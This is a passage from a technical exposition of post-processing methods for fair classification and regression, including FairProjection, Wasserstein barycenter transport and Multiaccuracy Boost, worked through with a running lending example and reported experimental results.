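The choice between KL divergence and cross-entropy hardly matters here. The last row shows the equalized-odds version, where good borrowers average 0.58 in both groups and bad borrowers average 0.28. Equalized odds requires different shifts for different scores. The log-odds of B's high scorers rise by about 1.0, while those of its low scorers rise by only 0.23.

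None of the new scores are calibrated. A's high scorers now have a score of 0.70 but still repay 80% of the time, and B's low scorers have a score of 0.30 but repay 20% of the time. A loan officer who read these scores as repayment probabilities would underestimate repayment in group A and overestimate it in group B.

### Fair scores do not guarantee fair decisions

If the lender keeps accepting everyone who scores above 0.5, the correction changes no decisions, because the high scorers in both groups stay above the threshold and the low scorers stay below it. The same is true of the equalized-odds scores in the last row.

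Equal mean scores give equal acceptance rates only if the lender accepts each applicant at random, with probability equal to their score. Each group then has an expected acceptance rate of 41.4%, but only 65.6% of the decisions are correct, compared with 80% under the original rule and 71% under the best rule that satisfies demographic parity. Most of the drop from 80% comes from the randomness rather than the fairness correction. Even with the uncorrected scores, random decisions would be correct only 68% of the time, because the lender would refuse a fifth of the people who score 0.8 and accept a fifth of those who score 0.2.

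If scores were finely spread, the correction would change who passes a fixed threshold. Accepting people whose projected score exceeds 0.5 means accepting those whose original score exceeds 0.631 in group A or 0.369 in group B. This is Kamiran and colleagues' relabelling rule with a margin of 0.131. It would usually narrow the gap in acceptance rates, but there is no reason to expect it to close the gap exactly, because λ was set to equalise mean scores, not the shares of people above a threshold.

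### From the Fair Score Transformer to FairProjection

*Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2019) introduced an earlier method of this type, the Fair Score Transformer. It handles binary outcomes and minimizes cross-entropy. The constraints can be any linear inequalities on mean scores within groups, including versions of demographic parity and equalized odds. As in the derivation above, the corrected score has an explicit formula whose multipliers come from a convex dual problem. With unlimited data, this score has the lowest cross-entropy, relative to the true outcome probabilities, of any score that satisfies the constraints.

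The paper argues for the method mainly where people will use the scores themselves. It reports better trade-offs between fairness and score quality, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between score and outcome) and AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one).

In 2020, several researchers who later developed FairProjection derived the tilting formula for classifiers with any number of outcomes and a range of f-divergences, assuming that the data distribution was known exactly. FairProjection instead works from a sample. With two outcomes and cross-entropy, it reduces to the Fair Score Transformer.

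#### The constraint matrix

FairProjection expresses fairness gaps as ratios. For demographic parity with tolerance α, each group's rate for each outcome may differ from the overall rate by at most a fraction α of that overall rate. In the lending example, the overall mean score is 0.41, so group A's mean is 22% above it and group B's is 22% below. A tolerance of 0.22 or more would leave the scores almost unchanged, and α = 0 requires equal means.

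Each limit adds two rows to G, one for each direction in which it can be exceeded. Demographic parity among A groups and C outcomes therefore needs 2AC rows, and equalized odds needs 2AC², because it compares the groups separately for each true outcome. With five groups and five outcomes, parity needs 50 rows and equalized odds needs 250. When a person's group is unknown, G can use a second model's estimate of the group instead.

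Equalized odds raises another difficulty because the matrix must separate people by an outcome that is unknown at prediction time. FairProjection weights each person by the base model's probability for that outcome, so Alghamdi and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated. If it underestimates repayment in one group, the new scores can satisfy the constraint as computed from the model's probabilities while the true gap remains. Demographic parity avoids this problem when the groups are known, because its matrix rows then depend only on group membership.

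#### Solving the dual problem

On a sample of N people, FairProjection minimises the dual objective plus a small penalty on large multipliers, which guarantees a unique solution. The penalty corresponds to allowing slight violations of the constraints. Its weight in the experiments was 1/√N, so it shrinks as the sample grows. A solution always exists for the three criteria the paper considers, because giving every outcome the same probability for everyone satisfies all three.

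The algorithm uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large problem into small ones and repeatedly brings their answers into agreement. Each person i gets their own copy v_i of the exponents in the tilting formula. In the final solution these must equal −G(x_i)ᵀλ, where λ is shared by everyone. Each round has three steps:

1. For each person separately, find the v_i that minimises that person's part of the dual objective plus a penalty for disagreeing with the current λ.
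2. Pool the results and update λ by solving a small quadratic problem with one unknown for each constraint.
3. For each person, add the remaining disagreement between v_i and λ to a running total, which changes the penalty in the next round.

The first step takes the most computation, but a graphics processor can do it for many people at once. With KL divergence, the step repeats a short formula until the result converges. With cross-entropy, it finds the root of an equation in one unknown.

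#### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem shows that the distance between the current multipliers and the solution for the sample shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The number of rounds needed is therefore proportional to log N, and the total computing time grows as N log N. The proof in the published version of Alghamdi and colleagues' paper requires the constraints to be linearly independent across the sample, which adding a little noise can ensure.

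The second theorem extends the analysis to new people by bounding the dual objective over the whole population when the multipliers are fitted to the sample. With any chosen probability below 1, the objective exceeds its best possible value by at most an amount of order 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound.

The theorem bounds unfairness only indirectly. Apart from its sign, the value of each constraint equals the slope of the dual objective with respect to the corresponding multiplier. A smooth convex function can be within ε of its minimum and still have a slope of order √ε, so the theorem implies only that violations are at most of order N^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data, though actual violations may be much smaller. Even this weaker guarantee applies only to mean scores, or to decisions drawn at random from them, and not to decisions made with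 a threshold.

### How FairProjection performed

Alghamdi and colleagues compared FairProjection with five other methods on four datasets. Two were COMPAS and Adult, a widely used set of American census records for predicting income. The third was HSLS, a study of American high school students with 14,509 usable records. The fourth came from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, and had about 1.4 million usable records. On ENEM, the task was to predict humanities scores from demographic and household information.

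The measure of unfairness was mean equalized odds, the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. On HSLS, FairProjection reduced it from 0.17 to 0.04 while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, the smallest loss of any method tested. Hardt and colleagues' correction achieved smaller gaps on HSLS and on a sample of 50,000 ENEM records, but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. Relabelling near the threshold lost accuracy when the permitted gap was small.

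The strongest competitor was the reductions method, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018. It imposes the constraint during training by fitting the model repeatedly, and its results were about as good as FairProjection's. It took far longer, however, on the full ENEM data:

| Method | Lets the user vary the permitted gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions | Yes | 223.6 |
| Relabelling near the threshold | Yes | 16.9 |
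| FairProjection, KL divergence | Yes | 11.6 |
| FairProjection, cross-entropy | Yes | 11.3 |
| Hardt and colleagues' correction | No | 5.9 |
| Withholding scores to keep calibration | No | 5.3 |

FairProjection's times include about ten minutes to train the base model. With the model already trained, the KL version took 1.63 minutes. Part of the speed advantage comes from the graphics processor, because the same correction took 25.3 minutes without parallel computing. With training, the total is about 35 minutes, still roughly a sixth of the time for reductions. On the much smaller HSLS data, Alghamdi and colleagues recorded 4.5 seconds for FairProjection and 81.1 seconds for reductions.

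Results were weaker with more outcomes and groups. Alghamdi and colleagues report a typical fall in unfairness from 0.22 to 0.14 when predicting five levels of exam score for five racial groups. Accuracy hardly changed, but it was already low. In a similar test with five levels and two groups, the base model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They warn that performance may get worse as the number of groups, outcomes and constraints grows.

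The paper defines a decision as a random draw from the scores, but neither its account of the experiments nor the guide to its code, *Fair Projection*, specifies whether the tests used such draws or took the most probable outcome. The accuracy figures suggest that the tests took the most probable outcome. Random draws usually make many more mistakes, as in the lending example, but FairProjection matched the accuracy of methods that output yes-or-no decisions. If so, the smaller gaps are an empirical finding about thresholded decisions, and the theory does not guarantee them.

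### Putting the constraint on the decision

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) avoids this ambiguity by imposing demographic parity on the predicted outcome itself. With two groups and any number of outcomes, the goal is the most accurate rule under which the groups receive each outcome at rates that differ by at most ε. The best rule adds a constant to each outcome's probability and predicts the outcome with the largest total. The constants depend on the outcome and the group. With two outcomes, this amounts to a separate threshold for each group.

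The result requires that ties almost never occur, so the method adds random noise to each probability, of at most 0.00001 in the experiments. The noise is negligible when scores vary finely, but in the lending example it randomly decides which applicants with tied scores get loans. At exact parity, the adjusted thresholds fall at 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B. About 77% of A's high scorers and 23% of B's low scorers get loans, along with all of B's high scorers. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 38.5%, and accuracy is 71%, over five points higher than with random draws from the projected scores.

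The method can use two separate datasets. The first, with known outcomes, trains the base model. The second needs only features and groups, and sets the constants. For any base model, however inaccurate, the expected gap between groups on new people is at most

ε + C/√N,

where N is the size of the second dataset and C depends only on the number of outcomes and the share of the smaller group. Unlike FairProjection's theorem, this bounds the unfairness of the decisions directly. Accuracy has no such protection, because it depends on how well the base model estimates the true probabilities.

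Keeping the datasets separate mattered. In simulations with six outcomes, Denis and colleagues also set the constants using the same data that had trained the model. The corrected rule was then sometimes less fair than the uncorrected one when applied to new people, which they attribute to overfitting.

They also tested FairProjection on two small datasets. One records cannabis use and personality traits for 1,885 people, divided by whether they had a college degree, and the other covers violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. When they asked for exact parity, FairProjection left a gap, whereas their own rule came close to the requested level with competitive accuracy. One would expect such a gap if a method equalises mean scores but is tested on the most probable outcome. At looser settings, the comparison is harder to interpret because FairProjection's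 tolerance is a ratio and theirs is a difference in rates.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) uses a classifier that gives each person a probability for each possible prediction and then draws one at random. The expected error and the constraints are both linear in these probabilities, so finding the best classifier is a linear programme. This was also true for Hardt and colleagues, but here the probabilities can depend on all of a person's features.

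Lagrange multipliers again set a penalty for each constraint. The best classifier gives each person the prediction with the lowest sum of expected error and constraint penalties, and randomises only between tied predictions. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 for accepting someone in group A and −0.6 for accepting someone in group B. For A's high scorers, the total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for accepting and 0.8 for rejecting. For B's low scorers, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for accepting and 0.2 for rejecting. Both are ties, so randomising among these people can equalise the acceptance rates with no further loss of accuracy, again reaching 71%.

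To compute the prices from data, Chzhen and colleagues add an entropy term to the objective, which rewards spreading probability over several predictions. This smooths the problem, and the probability of each prediction then falls exponentially as its total cost rises. The KL projection has the same structure, because

Σ_c h_c log(h_c / p_c) = Σ_c h_c (−log p_c) − entropy of h.

The projection penalizes predicting outcome c by −log p_c and gives the entropy term a fixed weight of 1. Random draws from projected scores are so inaccurate because of this weight. A smaller weight concentrates the probability on the prediction with the lowest penalty and brings the rule closer to the most accurate fair rule.

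The same approach covers requirements other than fairness. A hospital could let a model abstain on at most 5% of patients and minimise its errors on the rest. A company replacing an old model could limit churn, the share of predictions that change. Users can combine such limits with demographic parity or equalized odds, as long as some classifier satisfies all of them with some margin. Chzhen and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds on the error and the constraint violation, but the bounds depend on how accurately the user has estimated the costs. For demographic parity with known groups, only the groups' shares of the population need estimating. Equalized odds also requires estimating the probability of each outcome for each person, so errors in the base model can again leave a gap between the groups.

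## Moving the groups' score distributions to a common one

Equalising the groups' mean scores can widen the gap in acceptance rates at some thresholds. With the KL-projected scores from the lending example, a threshold of 0.2 would accept everyone in group B and half of group A, a gap of 50 percentage points. With the uncorrected scores, the gap was at most 30 points at any threshold.

Oneto and Chiappa use a stricter criterion, strong demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. Acceptance rates are then equal at every threshold, which matters when several lenders apply different thresholds to the same score. The criterion also suits regression, which predicts a quantity such as a salary, grade or insurance price and may not involve a threshold.

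The usual measure of violations is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest difference between two groups in the share of people at or below any one value. For scores, this is the largest gap in acceptance rates at any threshold. The KS distance is 0.30 for the lender's original scores and 0.50 for the projected ones.

### Quantiles and the cost of moving a distribution

A group's quantile function Q(u) gives the score at rank u, which is the lowest score s for which at least a share u of the group scores s or below. At rank 0.6, the score is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Conversely, the cumulative distribution function F(s) gives the share of the group that scores s or below.

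Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. If moving a score costs the square of the distance, the lowest possible average cost is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. For distributions of single numbers it is

W₂²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u))² du.

The formula pairs equal ranks because this minimizes the total squared distance the scores move. If scores a < b must move to c < d, sending a to d and b to c increases that total by 2(b − a)(d − c) compared with sending a to c and b to d. In the lending example, the groups' quantiles differ by 0.6 between ranks 0.5 and 0.8 and agree elsewhere, so W₂² = 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108.

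The Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' score distributions is the distribution with the smallest weighted average of squared Wasserstein distances to them, where each group's weight p_s is its share of the population. At each rank u, the weighted mean of the groups' quantiles Q_s(u) minimizes the weighted average of squared distances to those quantiles, so the barycenter's quantile function is Σ_s p_s Q_s(u).

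### The most accurate prediction under full parity

Two teams independently found the best prediction under this criterion: Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. Let f*(x, s) be the average outcome for people with features x in group s, which is the best unconstrained prediction under squared error. The best prediction with the same distribution in every group is

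g*(x, s) = Σ_r p_r Q_r(F_s(f*(x, s))),

where r runs over all the groups. The rule finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and returns the weighted average.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate this method with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 25% of candidates, and the median predicted salary is $40,000 in the minority and $48,000 in the majority. Both median candidates then get $46,000, the average of the two medians weighted by group size. Chzhen and colleagues point out that paying such a pair costs $4,000 more than before. The total wage bill does not change, however, because there are three majority candidates for every minority one, and their three losses of $2,000 offset the minority candidate's gain of $6,000.

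The proof also shows how much error full parity must add. The mean squared error of any prediction g is that of f* plus the mean of (f* − g)², and only the second term depends on g. If g satisfies full parity, it has the same distribution ν in every group. Within group s, g then moves the distribution μ_s of f* to ν, so the mean of (f* − g)² in that group is at least W₂²(μ_s, ν). The added error is therefore at least Σ_s p_s W₂²(μ_s, ν), and this sum is smallest when ν is the barycenter. Matching ranks achieves that minimum when the predictions have no ties, and breaking ties at random can achieve it when they do.

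In the lending example, the result is:

| Position within the group | Score in A | Score in B | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Next 30% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Top 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Three fifths of A's high scorers drop to 0.5, and three eighths of B's low scorers rise to 0.5. Since people with the same score tie for rank, a lottery decides who moves. In each group, 30% of people move by 0.3, so the mean squared change is 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. For two groups, this minimum always equals p₁p₂W₂²(μ₁, μ₂), which here is a quarter of 0.108. Equalising only the means would take a mean squared change of 0.0081, with every score in A lowered by 0.09 and every score in B raised by 0.09.

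A threshold just above 0.5 now accepts 20% of each group, and one just below it accepts 50%. These are the two demographic parity rules from the earlier table, both 71% accurate. The new scores are also calibrated over the whole population, because half of the people who score 0.5 would repay. But among people with that score, 80% of those in group A would repay and 20% of those in group B, so the scores are no longer calibrated within each group.

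For classification, Oneto and Chiappa recommend using absolute distance instead of squared error, which gives the Wasserstein-1 barycenter. This changes the fewest decisions on average if every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The common score at each rank is then a weighted median of the groups' scores instead of a weighted mean. With two groups of unequal size, that median is always the larger group's score, so the correction changes only the smaller group's scores.

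### A parity guarantee for any base model

To apply the formula, Chzhen and colleagues need a trained model and a sample of people from each group, but not those people's outcomes. They add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties, then split each group's sample in two. They use one half to determine a new person's rank and the other to obtain the quantiles. Once the samples are sorted, correcting each new person's prediction takes only a quick search, though it requires knowing the person's group.

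However bad the base model is, the expected KS distance between two groups on new people is at most

6 / √(N + 1),

where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. The guarantee needs no assumption about the data because ranks behave the same way for any continuous distribution, and the random numbers make the predictions continuous. The bound is cautious. It takes 3,600 people in the smaller sample to bring it down to 0.10 and about 360,000 to reach 0.01, but actual gaps were much smaller in tests on five datasets. The table shows the results with random forests, models that average many decision trees.

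| Prediction | Groups | Squared error, before → after | KS distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | Share of black residents | 0.020 → 0.033 | 0.45 → 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.046 → 0.064 | 0.11 → 0.02 |
| Young Americans' grades | Race | 0.055 → 0.070 | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades | Gender | 3.59 → 4.18 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| First-semester university grades | Gender | 1.31 → 1.49 | 0.10 → 0.01 |

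The error rose by 14% to 65%. Compared with a regression version of the reductions method, the transport method had about 12% more error on average and about 53% less unfairness. Error here is measured against the recorded outcomes, so if the records understate one group's performance, some of the added error is the intended correction.

### Stopping part of the way

An institution that finds full parity too expensive can move each prediction only part of the way, which Oneto and Chiappa call partial transport. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, give the best compromise when a fraction α of the original unfairness may remain, with unfairness measured by the weighted squared distance to the barycenter:

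f_α = √α · f* + (1 − √α) · f₀,

where f₀ is the fully fair prediction. They state it for a version of parity described below, but it holds for strong demographic parity too. The added error is (1 − √α)² times that of full parity. With α = 1/4, everyone moves halfway, which removes three quarters of the unfairness for a quarter of the cost.

This trade-off depends on how unfairness is measured. In the lending example, moving halfway changes the affected people's scores to 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender still accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, as before. The correction has only narrowed the range of thresholds at which the gap appears.

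Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, limit the KS distance instead, which caps the gap at every threshold. Their method gives each group its own target distribution, within the permitted distance of the others, and chooses the targets that add the least error. In the example, reducing the gap from 30 points to 10 adds 0.018 to the error. Removing two thirds of the gap therefore adds two thirds of the error that removing all of it would, so partial correction no longer appears to give a disproportionate benefit.

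### Keeping the sample private

Xian and colleagues' method is mainly meant to protect the privacy of the people whose records determine the correction. It satisfies differential privacy, so replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection.

The algorithm sorts the predictions into k bins and counts the people from each group in each bin. It adds random noise to the counts and adjusts them so that they again form valid distributions. A linear programme then computes the barycenter and the probability of moving a prediction from each bin to every other bin. These later steps use only the noisy counts, so they reveal nothing further about individuals.

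Using more bins reduces rounding error but leaves fewer people in each, which makes the estimated distributions less reliable. Only the unreliable estimates reduce fairness, so the fairness guarantee improves with fewer bins. With a single bin, everyone gets the same prediction, which is perfectly fair but useless for telling people apart.

Xian and colleagues tested the correction on crime data and on records of 21,983 law school applicants. To isolate its effect, they applied it to the true outcomes rather than to a model's predictions. Privacy made little difference except at the strictest setting, ε = 0.1, or with very many bins. When data were scarce or the noise was large, requiring exact parity could increase the error without making the predictions fairer, because the algorithm was matching noise.

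### Whether parity makes learning harder

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) shows that, for large classes of problems, training a fair model directly cannot do much better than correcting a finished model with the same data. The standard is minimax optimality, meaning the lowest possible worst-case error over a stated family of data distributions.

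Fukuchi proves that the minimax error of fair regression is at least that of ordinary regression, and at most a constant times the sum of that error and the error of estimating the transport maps. Ordinary regression is often the harder task, because the base model may have to predict from an image or a long text, while a transport map only takes one number to another. When ordinary regression is harder, the fair error shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary one, so a developer can concentrate on building the best ordinary model and correct it afterwards.

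Parity still reduces accuracy. The theorem measures the distance to the best fair prediction, and the 0.027 in the lending example remains however much data the lender collects.

Fukuchi's bound can shrink faster than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples, if the transport maps are smooth enough, which Chzhen and colleagues' earlier bound could not do. But the theorem assumes that the maps stretch or compress differences between predictions by no more than a fixed factor, which rules out scores concentrated at two values. Fukuchi also notes that the estimator may be hard to compute.

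### Parity only at chosen levels

Fairness rules often concern only a few points of a distribution. European and British pay-reporting rules cover medians and quartiles, and auditors of lenders check approval rates at the cut-offs in use. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires equality between groups only at chosen thresholds z₁, …, z_M. The user can fix the share of every group that must fall at or below each threshold, or require only that the groups' shares match.

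For a person in group s, the corrected prediction is the value y on a fine grid that minimises

p_s (y − f*(x, s))² + Σ_m λ_{s,m} · 1{y ≤ z_m}.

The last term adds λ_{s,m}, which may be negative, whenever y is at or below z_m. Most predictions stay where they are, apart from rounding to the grid. A prediction crosses a threshold only if doing so lowers the last term by more than it raises the squared-distance term, and it then stops just on the other side.

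In the lending example, equalising acceptance rates only at a threshold of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.0135, half that of full parity. The lender could lower the scores of 300 high scorers in group A to 0.5 and leave group B unchanged. But at a threshold of 0.4, it would still accept 50% of A and 20% of B. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen levels can hide disparities elsewhere in this way, and advise users to publish the levels and test alternatives.

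They also object that optimal transport is sensitive to outliers. This is true of averaging quantiles, since a few extreme predictions in one group change what the top-ranked people in every group receive. In their simulations and on the crime data, constraints at a few levels distorted the predictions less than full parity did. As with Chzhen and colleagues' method, the parity guarantee holds for any base model.

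### Do equal ranks deserve equal predictions?

Strong demographic parity does not require a correction to preserve ranks within a group. If the lender assigned the common distribution to group B in reverse order, so that the people least likely to repay got the best scores, the groups' distributions would still be identical. Rank matching comes from minimising squared error, and a separate argument is needed to show that it treats individuals fairly.

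In their salary example, Chzhen and colleagues propose that candidates with the same rank in their own groups should get the same pay. I find this convincing if skill has the same distribution in both groups and discrimination lowers one group's pay without changing the order within it, because a candidate's rank then measures skill better than their market salary does. But if discrimination lowers some members' pay more than others', for instance mothers' more than other women's, the order within the group is already wrong, and the correction preserves it.

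The principle also fails when the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts. At rank 0.6 in the lending example, the predicted chance of repaying is 80% for a person in group A and 20% for a person in group B, yet both get a score of 0.5. If those predictions are accurate, people with the same rank are not equally likely to repay.

Generali Lince and colleagues aim for counterfactual fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same when a person's group changes but their underlying ability does not. They assume that ability is independent of group and that a known formula recovers it from a person's features and group. Under their causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to strong demographic parity at each level of ability. The best correction therefore uses the same barycenter formula, but replaces each person's overall rank with their rank among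 members of their own group who have the same ability.

This method needs more data because it must estimate a separate distribution for each group at each level of ability. Generali Lince and colleagues divide ability into intervals and prove that, in the worst case, the squared error relative to the best fair prediction cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/3) as the sample size n grows. Their method achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the squared error can therefore take about eight times as much data.

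They constructed a case in which ability raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. Matching people by overall rank then pairs the most able in one group with the least able in the other. Chzhen and colleagues' method removed the overall gap between the groups but left 25% of the counterfactual unfairness. Matching within ability levels removed nearly all of that unfairness, but its error was 18% larger.

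The results on real data were less clear. Generali Lince and colleagues predicted first-year law school grades for black and white students, and estimated ability in two ways. One was a structural causal model, which specifies how ability and race produce the observed grades and test scores. With this model, matching overall ranks left 8.8% of the counterfactual unfairness, and matching within ability levels left 0.9%. The two matching methods had almost the same error, so overall ranks were a reasonable approximation.

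A variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables from data, estimated each student's ability. With these estimates, matching overall ranks made counterfactual unfairness 16.6 times as large as it was without correction. Matching ranks within ability levels reduced it to 20% of its uncorrected value but left 77% of the overall gap between black and white students. If ability were independent of race, as the method assumes, parity at every ability level would have closed that gap too. The autoencoder's estimates probably included part of the difference between the groups, which the correction then treated as a difference in ability.

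## Multiaccuracy and the removal of average error in subgroups

Multiaccuracy requires the average score in every subgroup of a chosen collection to match the share of people in that subgroup with a positive outcome. Unlike a parity constraint, which can force a lender to change scores that are already correct, it calls for changes only where scores are wrong. In the lending example, the scores meet this requirement for groups A and B but not for the recent immigrants in group B, whose scores are too low on average.

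### The definition and the subgroup class

Write f(x) for the score of a person with features x and y for that person's outcome, so that the residual is f(x) − y. A function c represents a subgroup by taking the value 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, and values in between can represent partial membership. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a model multiaccurate for a subgroup class C, with permitted error α, if

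E[c(x) · (f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C,

where E is the average over the population. The class normally contains −c along with every c, so the condition limits underestimates as well as overestimates.

Because the average runs over the whole population, errors in small subgroups count for less. In a subgroup that makes up a share γ of the population, scores can be wrong by as much as α/γ on average. The immigrants are 5% of the lender's applicants and their scores are 0.4 too low, so the violation is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the lender's model still passes at α = 0.02. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which introduced the requirement to the fairness literature as "accurate in expectation", averages within each subgroup instead. The permitted error is then the same for all subgroups, but the paper's guarantees cover only those above a minimum size.

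A larger class protects more people, but it cannot include every possible subgroup. One such subgroup is exactly the people who will repay, and scores that are right on average both there and among everyone else must predict every outcome perfectly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proposes limiting the class to subgroups that a computation of limited size can identify from people's features. Suppose that, once the outcomes are known, someone points to a set of people who did better than the model predicted. The model may have missed something about them, or they may have been lucky. It is reasonable to blame the model only if someone could have identified the set from the data in advance.

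One such class consists of all subgroups defined by the values of four features. These subgroups overlap, and they include many that no law mentions, such as young women who rent and have changed jobs recently. With 30 yes-or-no features, the class has about 438,000 subgroups.

### An error that no single feature reveals

Suppose the population divides equally into four cells by sex and region, and the model gives everyone a score of 0.5. The true rates of positive outcomes are:

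| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both sexes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model is right on average for women, men, the north and the south. If the class contains only these four subgroups, the model is multiaccurate with α = 0, although its scores are off by 0.2 in every cell. If the class also contains the cells, each cell has a violation of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

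Correcting the cells lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which every score was wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected scores give the right answer for 70% of people, whereas the original scores are the same for everyone.

A logistic regression on sex and region would produce exactly these faulty scores, because neither feature alone predicts the outcome. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that ordinary training already yields multiaccuracy for simple classes. If a regression's residuals still correlated with one of its features, changing that feature's coefficient would improve the fit. An audit is therefore most useful when its subgroup class is richer than the class of functions the model could fit, or when the audit data come from a different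 population than the training data.

### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs the base model's scores and a fairly small set of people with known outcomes, the audit set. It works as follows:

1. Split the population into people whom the base model scores above 1/2 and people whom it scores at or below 1/2.
2. Train the auditor to predict the residuals from people's features, once for the whole population and once for each half. The auditor is a simple learning algorithm, such as a shallow decision tree or ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). Each fit gives a function h with values between −1 and 1.
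3. Estimate the violation E[h(x)(f(x) − y)] for all three fits and take the largest. If it is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds f / (1 − f) by e^(−ηh(x)) for everyone in the part of the population with the largest violation, where η is a small step size. Then return to step 2 with fresh data.

The update has the same form as FairProjection's tilting formula, but its exponent comes from errors the auditor found rather than from a constraint between groups. In the four-cell example, a good auditor returns h = −1 in the two cases where the score is too low and h = 1 in the other two, which gives a violation of 0.2. With η = 0.1, the first round moves the scores to 0.525 and 0.475. After eight rounds they are 0.69 and 0.31.

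The auditor could check the subgroups one at a time, but this is slow when there are hundreds of thousands. A learning algorithm can often find a violation much faster. The function it returns doesn't have to belong to the class, because any h that correlates with the residuals can improve the scores. However, an audit done this way can pass even when violations remain. For instance, a linear auditor that uses only sex and region misses the errors in the four-cell example.

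#### Why the algorithm stops

Each update lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log f(x) for a person with a positive outcome and −log(1 − f(x)) for a person with a negative one. The derivative of this loss with respect to the log-odds is f(x) − y. The update shifts the log-odds by −ηh(x), so to a first approximation the loss falls by ηh(x)(f(x) − y). The curvature of the loss reduces this gain by at most η²h(x)². Averaged over the population,

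fall in loss ≥ η × violation − η².

Kim and colleagues assume that the algorithm estimates violations to within α/4 and updates only when the estimate is at least 3α/4. The true violation is then at least α/2, and with η = α/4 the loss falls by at least α²/16 in every round. Since the loss cannot go below zero, the number of rounds is at most 16 times the initial loss divided by α².

The algorithm typically stops well before this worst case. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, so at α = 0.05 the bound is about 4,400 rounds. In three of the experiments below, the algorithm stopped after 5, 7 and 50 rounds.

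A variant of the auditor fits the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, 1 / (1 − f − y), instead of the residual. This gives more weight to confident mistakes. If someone with a positive outcome has a score of 0.1, the residual is −0.9 and the derivative is −10. When the auditor can learn these derivatives well, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/α).

### From average error to wrong decisions

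Scores that are right on average can still lead to many wrong decisions. Kim and colleagues prove a link between the two, under a strong condition. Take a subgroup that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and a target function equal to −1 for its members with positive outcomes, 1 for its members with negative outcomes, and 0 for everyone else. If the class contains a function whose average distance from this target is at most τ, then in that subgroup

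share of wrong decisions ≤ 2(α + τ) / γ.

In the proof, multiplying the residuals by the target function turns every residual in the subgroup into its absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can no longer cancel. The factor of 2 appears because a decision is wrong only if the score is at least 1/2 away from the outcome.

The condition means that some function in the class already predicts the subgroup's outcomes almost perfectly. This is plausible when a person can tell the answer from a photograph. If the subgroup is 20% of the population, α is 0.005 and the function misclassifies 2% of the subgroup's members, the bound is 13%. The bound is useless for loans because even the best rule misclassifies a fifth of the lender's applicants, which alone brings the bound to 80%.

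#### The do-no-harm bound

A second theorem limits the damage that the algorithm can do to a subgroup for which the base model already works well. Suppose that the subgroup makes up at least a share γ of the population, that the auditor checks it directly, and that α ≤ βγ for some β. Then

new error rate ≤ 3 × old error rate + 4β.

The initial split at 1/2 makes this possible. Suppose the base model is wrong about 1% of the members it scores above 1/2. The other 99% have positive outcomes, and because the algorithm audits this half separately, the new scores there must average close to 0.99. If some fraction of the members have positive outcomes but new scores of 1/2 or below, they lower the average by at least half that fraction. High scores for the 1% with negative outcomes can offset at most 0.01 of this loss, so at most about 2% of members can become new mistakes. The original 1% may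 also remain wrong, so the new error is at most about three times the old. The term 4β covers the error that the audit permits.

For a subgroup that is 20% of the population, with α = 0.002, the bound allows an error rate of 1% to rise to 7%. Kim and colleagues regard the bound as very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice.

### Tests on face images

The main experiment follows Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. All three were right about 90% of the time, but accuracy differed by up to 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

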